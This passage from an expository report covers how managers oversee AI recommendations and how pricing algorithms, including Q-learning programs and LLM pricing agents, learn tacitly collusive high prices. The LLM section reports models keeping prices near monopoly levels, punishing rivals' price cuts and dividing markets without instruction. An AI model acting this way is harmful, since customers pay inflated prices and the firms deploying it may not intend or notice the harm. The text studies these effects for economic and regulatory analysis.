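The hotel managers often did not look at the recommendations. Other experiments measure how well people check work when that is their task.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) reports an experiment in which he hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each. Some received recommendations from an AI whose quality he randomly varied. Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each CV and were more likely to simply pick the applicant the AI recommended. Athey, Bryan and Gans's model predicts this result when effort responds strongly to the quality of the AI. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

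In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ask whether it matters what a firm calls its AI. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. About 31% said their leaders describe AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on an organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what.

About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. These were job descriptions for the human-resources managers and budget documents for the finance managers. Wiles and colleagues randomly told each manager one of three things about who had drafted them:

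- an AI tool that the manager had used;
- an AI employee called ALEX-3, who reported to the manager and appeared on the organisation chart;
- a human employee called Alex, who also reported to the manager and appeared on the chart.

The documents were identical. After excluding people who failed an attention check, Wiles and colleagues analysed 813 managers, 713 of whom had submitted scorable reviews.

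Across all these managers, calling the AI an employee had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Differences appeared only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their org charts.

| Outcome | AI tool, all managers | Effect of "AI employee" label | AI tool, firms with AI on the chart | Effect of "AI employee" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
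| Share of errors caught | 41% | 0 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% | −1.5 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of her flags that were correct. It fell by about 16% in firms with AI on the organization chart. Most accounts give this figure for "error detection". Requests for another review rose by about 44%. The human employee's label produced no comparable changes, so the effect doesn't seem to come from the word "employee" alone.

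Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers treat a tool's output as their own work and an employee's output as somebody else's. Holding an employee responsible makes sense because a manager can train, discipline or reward a person. Managers may also blame an AI, even though nobody can hold it responsible in those ways. One manager the researchers interviewed said that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

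The extra requests for review look less careless given the incentives. When asking for another review was free, almost every manager asked. In Wiles and colleagues' main measure, a manager who asked gained three prize tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more. Most caught fewer than half, so asking was often the right choice. In firms with AI on the organization chart, managers who reviewed ALEX-3's work made the right choice about 17 percentage points more often than those who reviewed a tool's work. Those reviewing ALEX-3 checked less well, but they also passed on more of the work that needed another review. Whether that helps a real firm depends on whether the next reviewer checks any better.

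These subgroup results are tentative. If 23% of the managers who finished the experiment came from firms with AI on the chart, there were only about 60 of them under each label. The shift in responsibility is also not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the results for accuracy and requests for review are.

No one assigned firms at random to put AI on their organization charts, and the firms that do so differ in other ways. Wiles and colleagues tested whether the pattern came from frequent AI use, firm size or the technology industry, and found that it didn't. They don't report the same test for seniority. In firms with AI on the chart, 43% of respondents held the most junior of three management ranks, compared with 30% elsewhere. A larger experiment that recruited mainly from firms with AI on the chart would show whether the effect is real.

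Wiles and colleagues marked their March 2026 draft as preliminary. In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Dunham (2026) reports that a version with a slightly different title appeared on 1 July. The July version still gives the 16% figure, and Dunham notes that the label barely mattered to most managers. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, also reports that the overall differences were insignificant.

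Businesses are most likely to encounter the finding through the summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, an article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the study. According to the summary, managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was labelled an employee. It cites a study of more than 1,200 managers but mentions neither the null result nor the subgroup. A reader would reasonably conclude that the label affects managers in general, which the experiment did not find.

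### Who is willing to delegate

Before a manager can approve or override a system's decisions, someone has to adopt the system. That decision often falls to a middle manager, and head office may not be able to force her to go along. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of football factories in Pakistan, where workers misled the owners about a new technology that would have cut costs, and few factories adopted it. The workers had no formal say over the technology, but the owners depended on them for information about it.

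Merritt and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain in November 2025. Each manager watched a video of about two minutes that presented evidence that AI raises productivity, evidence that it displaces workers, or, as a control, neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then answered questions about their plans for AI and for staff.

The video about displaced workers reduced managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the control group's average, compared with the roughly half expected if the video had no effect. It also reduced their staffing plans by about 0.2 standard deviations. Managers who saw it became more cautious about both AI and staffing, rather than planning to replace people with AI.

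The productivity video had no significant effect on average. Most managers probably had little to learn from it, since over 70% already felt positive about AI and about three quarters said their teams used AI at least weekly. The video did make managers more willing to promote AI if their teams had seldom used it.

People stated these intentions minutes after watching a video, and the intentions may fade or give way to pressure from superiors. The survey was also about adopting AI in general, and a manager who welcomes a chatbot for drafting emails might still refuse to let software approve refunds.

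In a 2026 survey, Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning asked 199 founders of North American technology startups how likely they would be to delegate customer service to a person alone, to a person working with AI, or to AI alone. On average, the founders put the probability at 74% for a person working with AI, 42% for a person alone and 39% for AI alone. The figures don't add up to 100% because the founders answered separately for each arrangement.

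Colaiacovo and Koning then showed some founders optimistic evidence about AI's performance in customer service and others pessimistic evidence. Compared with the pessimistic evidence, the optimistic evidence raised founders' estimates of the share of enquiries AI could handle as well as a skilled person by about 5 percentage points, and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4 points. But founders who agreed about how well AI performs still differed widely in how much they would delegate to it. A founder can think AI is good enough and still worry about an angry customer, or about losing touch with what customers complain about.

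Two thirds of these startups sold a product or service with a generative AI component, so their founders are probably keener on AI than most employers. Their preference for keeping a person involved is therefore informative, although they might choose differently when spending a real customer-service budget.

The managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment were similarly reluctant to let AI decide alone. Among those who thought an AI tool had drafted the documents, about 42% recommended letting such an assistant make at least some decisions without a person. The share was about 23 percentage points higher among those who thought a human employee had drafted the same documents. Calling the AI an employee made no significant difference. When they had to choose between improving the AI and hiring more staff, 88% of the AI-tool group chose improving the AI. They seem to have wanted to use AI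 more without giving it much authority to decide.

### When an approver still has real authority

A manager who reviews software's choices has real authority only if her review can change the result for a reason. Her acceptance rate doesn't show whether it can. Suppose software recommends 100 orders, and five contain serious mistakes. One manager reads all 100 and corrects those five. Another reads none of them carefully and changes five others out of habit. Both accept 95% of the orders, but only the first has real authority over the mistakes. A firm can tell the two apart by planting a few errors and counting how many each manager catches.

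An approver can have real authority over one aspect of a decision and almost none over another. At Zalando, pricing managers approve or reject category managers' price changes in groups that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts suits their country, without considering individual prices. They may have a good deal of control over how much Zalando discounts in Germany, but they have hardly any over the price of a particular pair of boots, even though that price needs their approval.

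The default matters too, as it did with the supermarket's milk order. At the hotels, the software had real authority only when a manager paid attention. If the hotels had let it set prices by default, as Zalando does, without giving managers any more time, the software would have decided most prices. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the hotels would have earned more, so an owner might gladly give up that control.

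Having time to review the work does little to help an approver who can't judge it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers who decide how much to delegate and how much to check, and finds that tiny differences in their ability to verify can lead to very different behaviour. Workers who verify well can produce better work with AI, while others rationally delegate too much and check too little, even if the AI makes the basic task more likely to succeed. Two managers with the same title and the same duty to approve, even a legal one, could therefore differ greatly in real authority. At the car-parts retailer, the merchants' overrides helped where they probably had information the tool lacked and did harm elsewhere, though their right to override was the same.

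Wiles and colleagues recommend that firms name a person who is accountable for each AI agent and set minimum standards for reviewing its work. This seems sensible, but their experiment didn't test it, and accountability alone may not be enough. The managers who reviewed an AI tool's documents accepted most of the responsibility for them but still missed 59% of the errors, with an average of four minutes available for each document.

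## How pricing software sets prices, and how it can learn to keep them high

The studies of Zalando and the hotels measured how well software set prices for one firm. But rivals may use pricing software too, and each program then responds to prices another program set. In computer simulations, such programs often end up charging more than the competitive price, although nobody told them to. Economists disagree about why this happens and how likely it is in real markets.

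### From sales data to a price

Suppose an online shop buys kettles for $20 and sells them for $30, while its main rival charges $32. The shop's pricing software first collects data, such as sales, costs, stock and the price on the rival's website.

The software then estimates demand. If the shop sold 100 kettles in a week at $30 and 85 in a similar week at $33, it seems to sell five fewer kettles for each extra dollar. It can therefore expect to sell 250 − 5p kettles at a price of p dollars. Real systems use much more data and allow for holidays and rivals' prices.

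Next, the software needs an objective, which a person chooses. Weekly profit is (p − 20) × (250 − 5p), and a price of $35 maximizes it. If the manager chooses to maximize revenue instead, the best price is $25 and weekly profit falls from $1,125 to $625. She can also add constraints, such as never charging more than $2 above the rival, which would limit the price to $34. The software posts the resulting price, records the week's sales, updates its estimate of demand and starts again.

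In pricing software, a missing limit on prices can matter more than a poor estimate. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) mentions two booksellers on Amazon whose programs followed each other's prices. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of repricing raised both prices by about 27%, and the book's price eventually reached nearly $24 million, which would take about 55 rounds from a starting price of $50. A maximum price in either program would have prevented this rise.

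The kettle software is a demand-based optimiser, but a rule that undercuts the rival by 1% needs no estimate of demand. It charges $31.68 and follows the rival down to a minimum the manager has set. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, contrast such rules with AI pricing, particularly reinforcement learning, which finds prices by trial and error, as the milk program found its order sizes.

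A language model can read the sales history, a rival's prices and an instruction in plain English, and reply with a price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that it needs no costly training for the particular market. But its pricing rule isn't written down anywhere, so a manager can't inspect it as she could a rule like "undercut by 1%".

Most of the research below concerns reinforcement learners, which are probably a minority of the pricing software in use. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) cites a study of the pricing tools that outside suppliers offer to sellers on platforms like Amazon. Suppliers claimed that 27% of these tools were self-learning, while 44% used simpler methods such as fixed rules.

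### Two programs that learned to charge more

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. In laboratory experiments, pairs of human sellers often manage it, but larger groups seldom do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether programs using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, could learn it by trial and error.

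In the paper's simulated market, two firms sell different brands. Each period, both firms set their prices at the same time, and each customer buys one of the brands or neither. Suppose there are 1,000 potential customers and each unit costs $1 to make. The paper's formulas then give a competitive price of about $1.47, at which each firm earns $223 per period. A monopolist that owned both brands would charge about $1.92 and earn $337 per period from each.

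Each program chooses from 15 prices and remembers only the two prices from the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. The program keeps a table with a value, Q, for each price in each situation, which is 3,375 values in all. Q estimates the total profit from charging that price now and the best prices afterwards. Each period's profit counts 95% as much as the previous period's. After every period, the program updates the value for the price it has just charged:

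new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + 0.95 × highest Q in the new situation).

The learning rate, α, determines how much the latest experience counts.

Suppose both firms have been charging $1.78 and earning $323 each. If this continued forever, it would be worth $323 / 0.05 = $6,460 to each firm. One program's table puts the value of cutting its price to $1.58 at $6,500, so it tries that. It wins customers from its rival and earns $355. The rival then lowers its own price, and the highest Q in this new situation is only $6,200. With α = 0.15, the value of the price cut becomes

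0.85 × 6,500 + 0.15 × (355 + 0.95 × 6,200) ≈ $6,462.

A second such experience reduces the value of cutting the price to about $6,430, which is less than the value of staying at $1.78, so the program stops cutting its price. It does this using only a table of values, without any representation of a rival or a threat.

The programs begin by choosing prices at random and gradually do so less often. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which this random experimentation fades. They ran 1,000 sessions for each, usually until neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. They then measured how far profits had risen with an index of profit gain:

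Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

An index of 0 means that the firms earn only the competitive profit, and 1 means that they earn as much as a monopolist. If each firm earns $320, then

Δ = (320 − 223) / (337 − 223) = 97 / 114 ≈ 0.85.

Across the 10,000 combinations, Δ ranged from about 0.70 to 0.90. Δ measures profits, and prices need not rise in the same proportion. Each firm would earn $320 if both charged about $1.77, which is 20% above the competitive price but only about two thirds of the way to the monopoly price. Raising the price further adds little profit because more customers leave.

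### Forcing one program to cut its price

Calvano and colleagues count high prices as proof of collusion only if the programs have also learned to make price cuts unprofitable. To test for this, they waited until the programs had settled on their strategies, forced one to charge less for a single period, and then let both go back to pricing as they had learned.

When both programs had been charging $1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the other responded by charging about $1.54, whether the cut was large or small. The program that had cut its price also charged a low price in the next period instead of going straight back to $1.78. In most cases, both returned to their old prices after five to seven periods.

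In the market with 1,000 customers, a cut to $1.58 earns the firm an extra $32 once. In the next period both firms charge about $1.54, and the firm that made the cut earns about $73 less than usual. Its profit stays below the usual level until prices recover. On average, the forced cut reduced the firm's discounted profits by 3% to 4%, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment work. A program without memory can't punish a rival's price cut, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter a program that gives no weight to future profits. In both cases, the programs learned to charge roughly the competitive price. This is good evidence that punishment was keeping prices high in the main experiment.

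The effect weakened in less favorable markets but didn't disappear. In the version of the experiment the researchers examined most closely, Δ was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. It was still 0.76 when one of two firms had half the other's costs. Random changes in demand reduced it to 0.80 or 0.70, depending on their size. When a firm entered and left the market at random, Δ fell below 0.60, and price cuts were often profitable.

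Calvano and colleagues did not test costs that fluctuate separately at each firm and stay high or low for a while. They note that such costs could make collusion harder to sustain. If a rival cuts its price, the program can't easily distinguish a response to lower costs from an attempt to take customers, so it can't easily determine whether to punish the cut.

### A century of hourly prices

These programs learn slowly. With settings in the middle of the range, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That is 97 years for a shop that changes prices hourly, and about 19 months for one that changes them every minute. No firm would knowingly let software try random prices on its customers for that long.

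Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise well before the programs settle, and that firms can train software in a simulation before using it. But coordination learned with one partner transfers badly to another. When they paired programs that had trained with different partners, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but a tenth of that time is still about ten years, which is long for a shop.

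Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, also warn against assuming that a program will behave in a real market as it did in training. Some kinds of reinforcement learning are faster because they can update many values after each period instead of one. So although the Q-learning result shows that programs can learn to collude, it is a poor guide to how long commercial software would take.

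### Strategy or mistake

Asker and colleagues show that programs can arrive at high prices without any punishment. In their simplest market, two firms sell identical goods that cost $2 to supply. Customers buy from the cheaper firm and pay up to $10. The programs consider only the current period's profit, so the threat of a future price war can't affect their prices.

The researchers compared two kinds of pricing program. One learns only from the price it charged. The other also calculates what every other price would have earned, given the rival's price. In 100 simulations with the first kind, the median price settled at $8.34, and the lowest was $5.06. With the second kind, every simulation ended at $2.13, which is a competitive price in this market.

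Suppose both firms charge $8.34 and split a single sale between them, each earning $3.17 on average. A firm that charged $8.24 would get the whole sale and earn $6.24. If the first kind of program tried $8.24 earlier, when its rival was cheaper, it sold nothing and lowered its estimate of what that price earns, so it may never try $8.24 again. The second kind calculates that $8.24 would earn $6.24 and undercuts its rival. The rival responds in the same way, and the two keep undercutting each other until almost no profit remains.

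Few firms could calculate exactly what every other price would have earned, because that requires a full model of demand. But Asker and colleagues found that merely building in the assumption that customers buy less at higher prices lowered the program's prices, and was much more effective than extra experimentation. They argue that real pricing software probably lies between the two extremes. A shopkeeper who sells out at $7 can infer something about demand at $8, and a firm that buys pricing software will usually want it to make similar inferences.

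A demand-based optimiser can make a similar mistake. Take the two dairies from earlier that each sell 10 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price) crates at a cost of $1 a crate, where the competitive price is $4. Suppose their programs happen to raise and lower prices together, and each ignores the other's price when it estimates demand. In each program's data, a $1 price rise loses only one crate, when it would lose two if the rival's price stayed the same. Each program therefore underestimates how much customers respond to its price and charges $5.50, the same price a monopolist that owned both dairies would charge. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that programs which ignore competitors may produce this kind of "collusion by mistake".

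In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated programs that operate batteries and found that these too reached seemingly collusive decisions. They attribute such results to imperfect exploration and argue that programs need not be especially sophisticated to produce them. In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) add that more sophisticated algorithms might increase competition.

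In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply that Asker and colleagues' programs explored differently. Those programs initially overestimated the value of every price, and moved on to another price when one fell short of its estimate. Calvano and colleagues maintain that programs that explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. The forced price cuts support this claim, because a program that had merely failed to find a profitable price cut would not be expected to respond to a forced one as these programs did.

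Both accounts can be right about different markets. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found both mechanisms among simulated traders in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. The traders learned to threaten each other when others did little random trading and prices revealed little of what traders knew. In other conditions, they earned high profits because of a learning bias that the paper calls "artificial stupidity".

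Customers pay more whether software keeps prices high by mistake or through collusion, but the mistake is probably easier to correct. In Asker and colleagues' example, a firm could nearly double its immediate profit by undercutting its rival, so a better program would quickly do so. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the best possible response to the rival's strategy would usually have earned a firm less than 0.5% more. Because better software would add so little profit there, collusion could survive an upgrade.

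### Programs compared with people

People also collude tacitly, so high prices among pricing programs don't show that automation makes markets less competitive. Werner compared people and programs in the same simple market. Sellers choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers buy from the cheapest seller if it charges no more than 4. The competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. Some of the 313 people in the laboratory experiment set prices, while others received the profits that a program earned. The people who set prices played three games of 11 to 25 rounds.

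| Sellers | Average price, people's first game | Average price, people's third game | Average price, programs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.14 | 2.84 | 3.97 |
| Three | 1.57 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

Two programs kept prices higher than two people did, even after the people had gained experience. With three sellers, the programs also kept prices higher than beginners did, but by the third game the difference was no longer significant. Adding a third seller lowered the programs' price much more than the experienced people's.

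The most successful programs learned a rule that game theorists call "win-stay, lose-shift". The program charges 4 if everyone charged 4 or everyone charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise charges 1. If one of two sellers cuts its price from 4 to 3, it earns 180 in that round instead of 120. In the next round, both charge 1 and earn 30 each, and then they return to 4. Over the two rounds, the seller that cut its price earns 210 instead of 240.

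This works less well with a human competitor, who may not realise that he has to charge 1 for a round before the program will go back to 4. Prices averaged 2.61 with one program and one person, not significantly different from the 2.48 with two people. With one program and two people, they averaged only 1.32, which is lower than with three people, though the difference is only weakly significant. The program would have raised its price only if both people had charged 1 in the same round. Replacing one human seller with a program can therefore help customers, but replacing all of them may not.

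Werner chose the programs in the mixed markets because they had performed best in simulations, and they had stopped learning before they competed with people. A program that kept learning might have found a way to cooperate with people or exploit them.

### When one firm can reprice faster

Brown and MacKay describe how software can raise prices without punishment or a mistake. They recorded the hourly prices of allergy drugs at five large American online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them early on Sunday mornings. When one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest retailers changed their own prices more often over the next three days.

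The two dairies show how a difference in speed affects prices. If they set prices at the same time, both charge $4 and earn $18. Now suppose dairy A changes its price once a week, while dairy B has software that responds immediately. Whatever A charges, B's most profitable price is

(12 + A's price) / 4.

B follows A's price changes, cutting its price when A does and raising it a little when A charges more. A price cut therefore wins A fewer customers than it would if B's price stayed the same. Taking B's responses into account, A earns the most by charging about $4.21, and B responds with about $4.05. A earns $18.08 and B earns $18.65. Both prices are above the competitive price, though B always chooses the price that earns it the most at the time and never punishes A.

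As in this example, the retailers that changed prices faster charged less. For the same products, the retailer that changed prices daily charged about 10% more than the fastest, and those that changed them weekly charged about 30% more. The retailers also differ in other ways, so these gaps don't measure how much software raised prices. To estimate that, Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the retailers' prices and market shares. In the model, average prices are 5% higher and profits 10% higher than they would be if all five retailers set prices simultaneously.

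Giving every firm equally fast software wouldn't necessarily restore competition. If every program's price depends on its rivals' prices, even simple formulas can support prices as high as a monopolist's. A seller that commits to following its rival's price gives the rival less reason to lower that price. The commitment is believable because firms usually change their pricing programs less often than the programs change prices. This is a form of the strategic delegation that Fershtman and Judd described, with a program in place of a manager's contract.

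### Language models as pricing agents

A language model could remove the long training period that makes collusion by Q-learning seem impractical. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two such models set prices in a market like Calvano and colleagues'. Each model saw both firms' past prices and its own sales, but not the formula for demand. The researchers instructed each model to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation, retaliation or that the competitor was a computer program. The models couldn't send each other messages.

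The models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and small changes in the instructions affected how high those prices went. One prompt repeated that the model should focus on long-run profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones, and profits came close to a monopolist's. A manager could therefore raise her customers' prices with an innocent-looking sentence, without intending to or noticing.

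The models also wrote out their reasoning, and those with the first prompt wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned the simulation to an earlier point, replaced a model's reasoning with text about avoiding a price war, and ran it again. The model then set substantially higher prices. In a separate analysis of the prices, the models tended to respond to a competitor's low price by lowering their own, and this response faded over several periods. The pattern resembles the punishment that Q-learning programs develop.

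Models may also avoid competing by choosing different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models decided how much of several goods to produce, and they divided the market between them.

Not every experiment finds collusion. In *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues adapted Fish and colleagues' method for two later OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. They ran it for 3,000 periods, compared with the 300 they report for the original experiment with GPT-4. Prices mostly fell to the competitive level. The o3-mini agents, which reason at more length, reached that level within 500 to 700 periods, while the GPT-4o agents sometimes hadn't reached it after 3,000. Bagaria and colleagues suggest that more capable models adjust to competitors faster and so are less likely to keep prices high.

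Newer evidence counts against that suggestion. In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, at high reasoning effort. They also cite a study in which human managers with stronger cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut competitors more and earned less. Bagaria and colleagues had only eight runs for each model. When GPT-4o set prices without a competitor, it found the most profitable price in only about a third of runs, so its low prices in competition might partly reflect poor pricing.

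The length of the experiment might explain the disagreement, because language models could keep prices high for a few hundred periods and then gradually begin to compete. The prompt probably doesn't explain it, because Bagaria and colleagues' instructions also stressed long-run profit. If competition took 500 to 700 periods to begin, customers would pay the higher prices for three or four weeks at a shop that reprices every hour, and for 16 to 23 months at one that reprices every day.

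## What pricing software has done to prices in real markets

Researchers studying a real market usually don't know which pricing program each seller uses or what the competitive price would be, whereas in a simulation they know the first and can calculate the second. Firms seldom announce that they have bought pricing software, and the firms that buy it may differ in other ways from those that don't. Even where the software clearly raises prices, it may do so by estimating demand better, without weakening competition. The field studies below handle these problems in different ways, and none fully solves all three.

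### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues used these prices in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017.

The researchers had no list of the stations that used pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a shorter article by two of them (Clark and Ershov, 2023), explains the method. The researchers tracked how many times a day each station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to the local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these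 changes fell within four weeks of each other.

A new manager could explain why a station went from changing its price four times a day to nine, but software is a better explanation if the station also started matching rivals within minutes in the same month. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

Adopters may still differ from other stations, since an ambitious new manager might buy software and also raise margins in other ways. The researchers therefore used an instrument, which is something that makes a station more likely to adopt but doesn't otherwise affect its margins. They chose adoption by the brand's head office, because a brand may subsidise the software or train its stations to use it. Head offices don't publish these decisions either, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations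 that had adopted as a proxy.

To see how an instrument works, suppose 60% of one brand's stations adopt pricing software and 5% of another's do, and margins rise by 0.55 cents a litre more at the first brand. Dividing that difference by the 55-percentage-point gap in adoption gives an estimated effect of adoption of 0.55 / 0.55 = 1 cent a litre.

The study found that adopting the software raised a station's margin, the difference between the retail and wholesale price, by about 15% on average. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. If the software had worked only by forecasting demand better, those stations should have gained too, so the result suggests that it weakened competition. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and they were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had.

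An earlier draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), reports the two-station markets separately. When only one station adopted pricing software, margins didn't change. When both did, margins rose by 38% and prices by 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. The increase began about a year after both had adopted the software. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This pattern is consistent with programs gradually learning that undercutting is unprofitable, as the simulated ones did.

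The weakest step is the inference about who adopted. A fast response to rivals is both a sign of adoption and part of the behaviour that the study attributes to the software. If a head office told its stations to match every price cut, they could look like adopters. The instrument wouldn't solve this, because the estimated effect of the software would include the effects of anything else the head office changed that summer. The estimates have also changed with the definition of adoption. The 2021 draft used three markers instead of four, classified about 30% of stations as adopters and found an average effect of 9%. The estimate for markets where every station adopted has risen from 28% in the first version (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*) to 38% in the 2021 draft and almost 40% later.

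### American apartment rents

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) used conference surveys, press releases and social media to identify property managers that had adopted pricing software, then matched them to annual rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. By 2019 the data covered about 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas, and a quarter of the buildings used pricing software. Nearly all of these used either RealPage's YieldStar or LRO, a rival product that RealPage bought in December 2017.

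The first finding is that the software makes rents respond more to both falls and rises in demand. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings using the software charged less than similar buildings nearby and had fewer empty flats. In the recovery, they charged more and had more empty flats.

A hypothetical building with 100 flats shows why a landlord would want software that adjusts rents to demand. In a slump, a manager who keeps the rent at $1,500 a month lets 88 flats and collects $132,000. If the software cuts the rent to $1,420, the landlord lets 95 flats and collects $134,900. In a boom, the manager lets 97 flats at $1,500 and collects $145,500. If the software raises the rent to $1,600, the landlord lets only 93 flats but collects $148,800. The landlord earns more with the software in both cases, but tenants benefit only in the slump.

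Higher rents in a boom therefore don't prove coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim next looked at neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software. The buildings using it there had higher rents and lower occupancy. If the software only helped landlords follow demand, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more buildings adopt it. The other product's share of the neighbourhood made no significant difference. But unusually high costs in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern, so the researchers also modelled what renters want.

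In that model, a typical building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 3.3% of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data raised rents by 1% together, they would lose only about 1.3%. Landlords who maximise their joint profit therefore charge more than landlords who each maximise their own.

Nobody can observe a building's true costs, but each theory of pricing predicts a markup, and subtracting that markup from the rent gives the costs the theory implies. Suppose rents are $1,550 where a building and its closest substitutes use the same software and $1,500 elsewhere. If every landlord maximises its own profit and markups are the same in both places, costs must happen to be $50 higher where the software is shared. If landlords using the software maximise joint profit, their higher markup explains the difference and costs can be equal. The test favours the theory that requires fewer coincidences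 like the $50 difference in costs.

For the years before the merger, the test favoured joint profit maximisation among RealPage users (test statistic 2.93) and among LRO users (2.67), where anything above 1.96 is significant. There was no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. For 2018 and 2019, the test of full coordination was inconclusive, perhaps because RealPage still ran the two products separately.

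In 2019, markups were on average about $25 per flat per month higher assuming managers maximized their joint profit than assuming each maximized its own. Across the 4.2 million flats whose managers use such software, that is $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion.

The $25 is the difference between two models' results, not an amount observed on tenants' bills. It depends heavily on estimates of how renters respond, which have changed. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also estimates the effect of coordination on rents, but it isn't independent evidence. An appendix by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, CEA (2024), shows that it took its figures for renters' responses from a 2024 version of the same study. Those figures were 4.8% for one building and 1.9% for all buildings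 together, while the current estimates are 3.3% and 1.3%.

The test also can't show how joint pricing came about. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software and mention several possibilities, including programs that learn to coordinate and programs that estimate demand incorrectly because they ignore competitors. Pooling landlords' data might also change rents without any collusion, and Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate this effect from coordination in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*.

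### Telling an agreement from independent adoption

When competitors use the same supplier's program, they may have chosen it independently or agreed to adopt it together. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, argues that prices can show which happened. The argument starts from the fact that suppliers design programs to sell, so the design depends on what firms will pay for.

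In a version of the earlier dairy example with many dairies in each town, each dairy sells 10 − 2 × (its own price) + (the average price of the others) crates, and each crate costs it $1. The competitive price is $4, at which each dairy earns $18. If half the dairies use a program that charges $4.50, the others do best to charge about $4.07. A dairy with the program then earns $18.50 and one without it earns $18.87, so both gain from the higher prices, but the one without the program gains more.

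A supplier that sells to one dairy at a time therefore can't get paid for raising prices. It does better with a program that follows changes in demand closely and leaves the average price at $4. If the dairies agree to adopt together, each compares $18.50 with the $18 it would earn if nobody adopted, and high prices become worth paying for. As more dairies join, fewer outsiders are left to undercut them, so the most profitable price rises. With θ for the share of dairies in the agreement, Harrington's formula for the average price that they charge becomes, in this example,

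1 + 36 / (12 − 3θ − θ²).

Suppose an investigator has prices from four towns for each of two programs, A and B.

| Share of dairies using the program | Predicted price with an agreement | Predicted price without one | Program A's actual average | Program B's actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $4.22 | $4.00 | $4.30 | $4.10 |
| 50% | $4.51 | $4.00 | $4.40 | $3.90 |
| 75% | $4.92 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $4.10 |
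| 100% | $5.50 | $4.00 | $5.50 | $3.95 |

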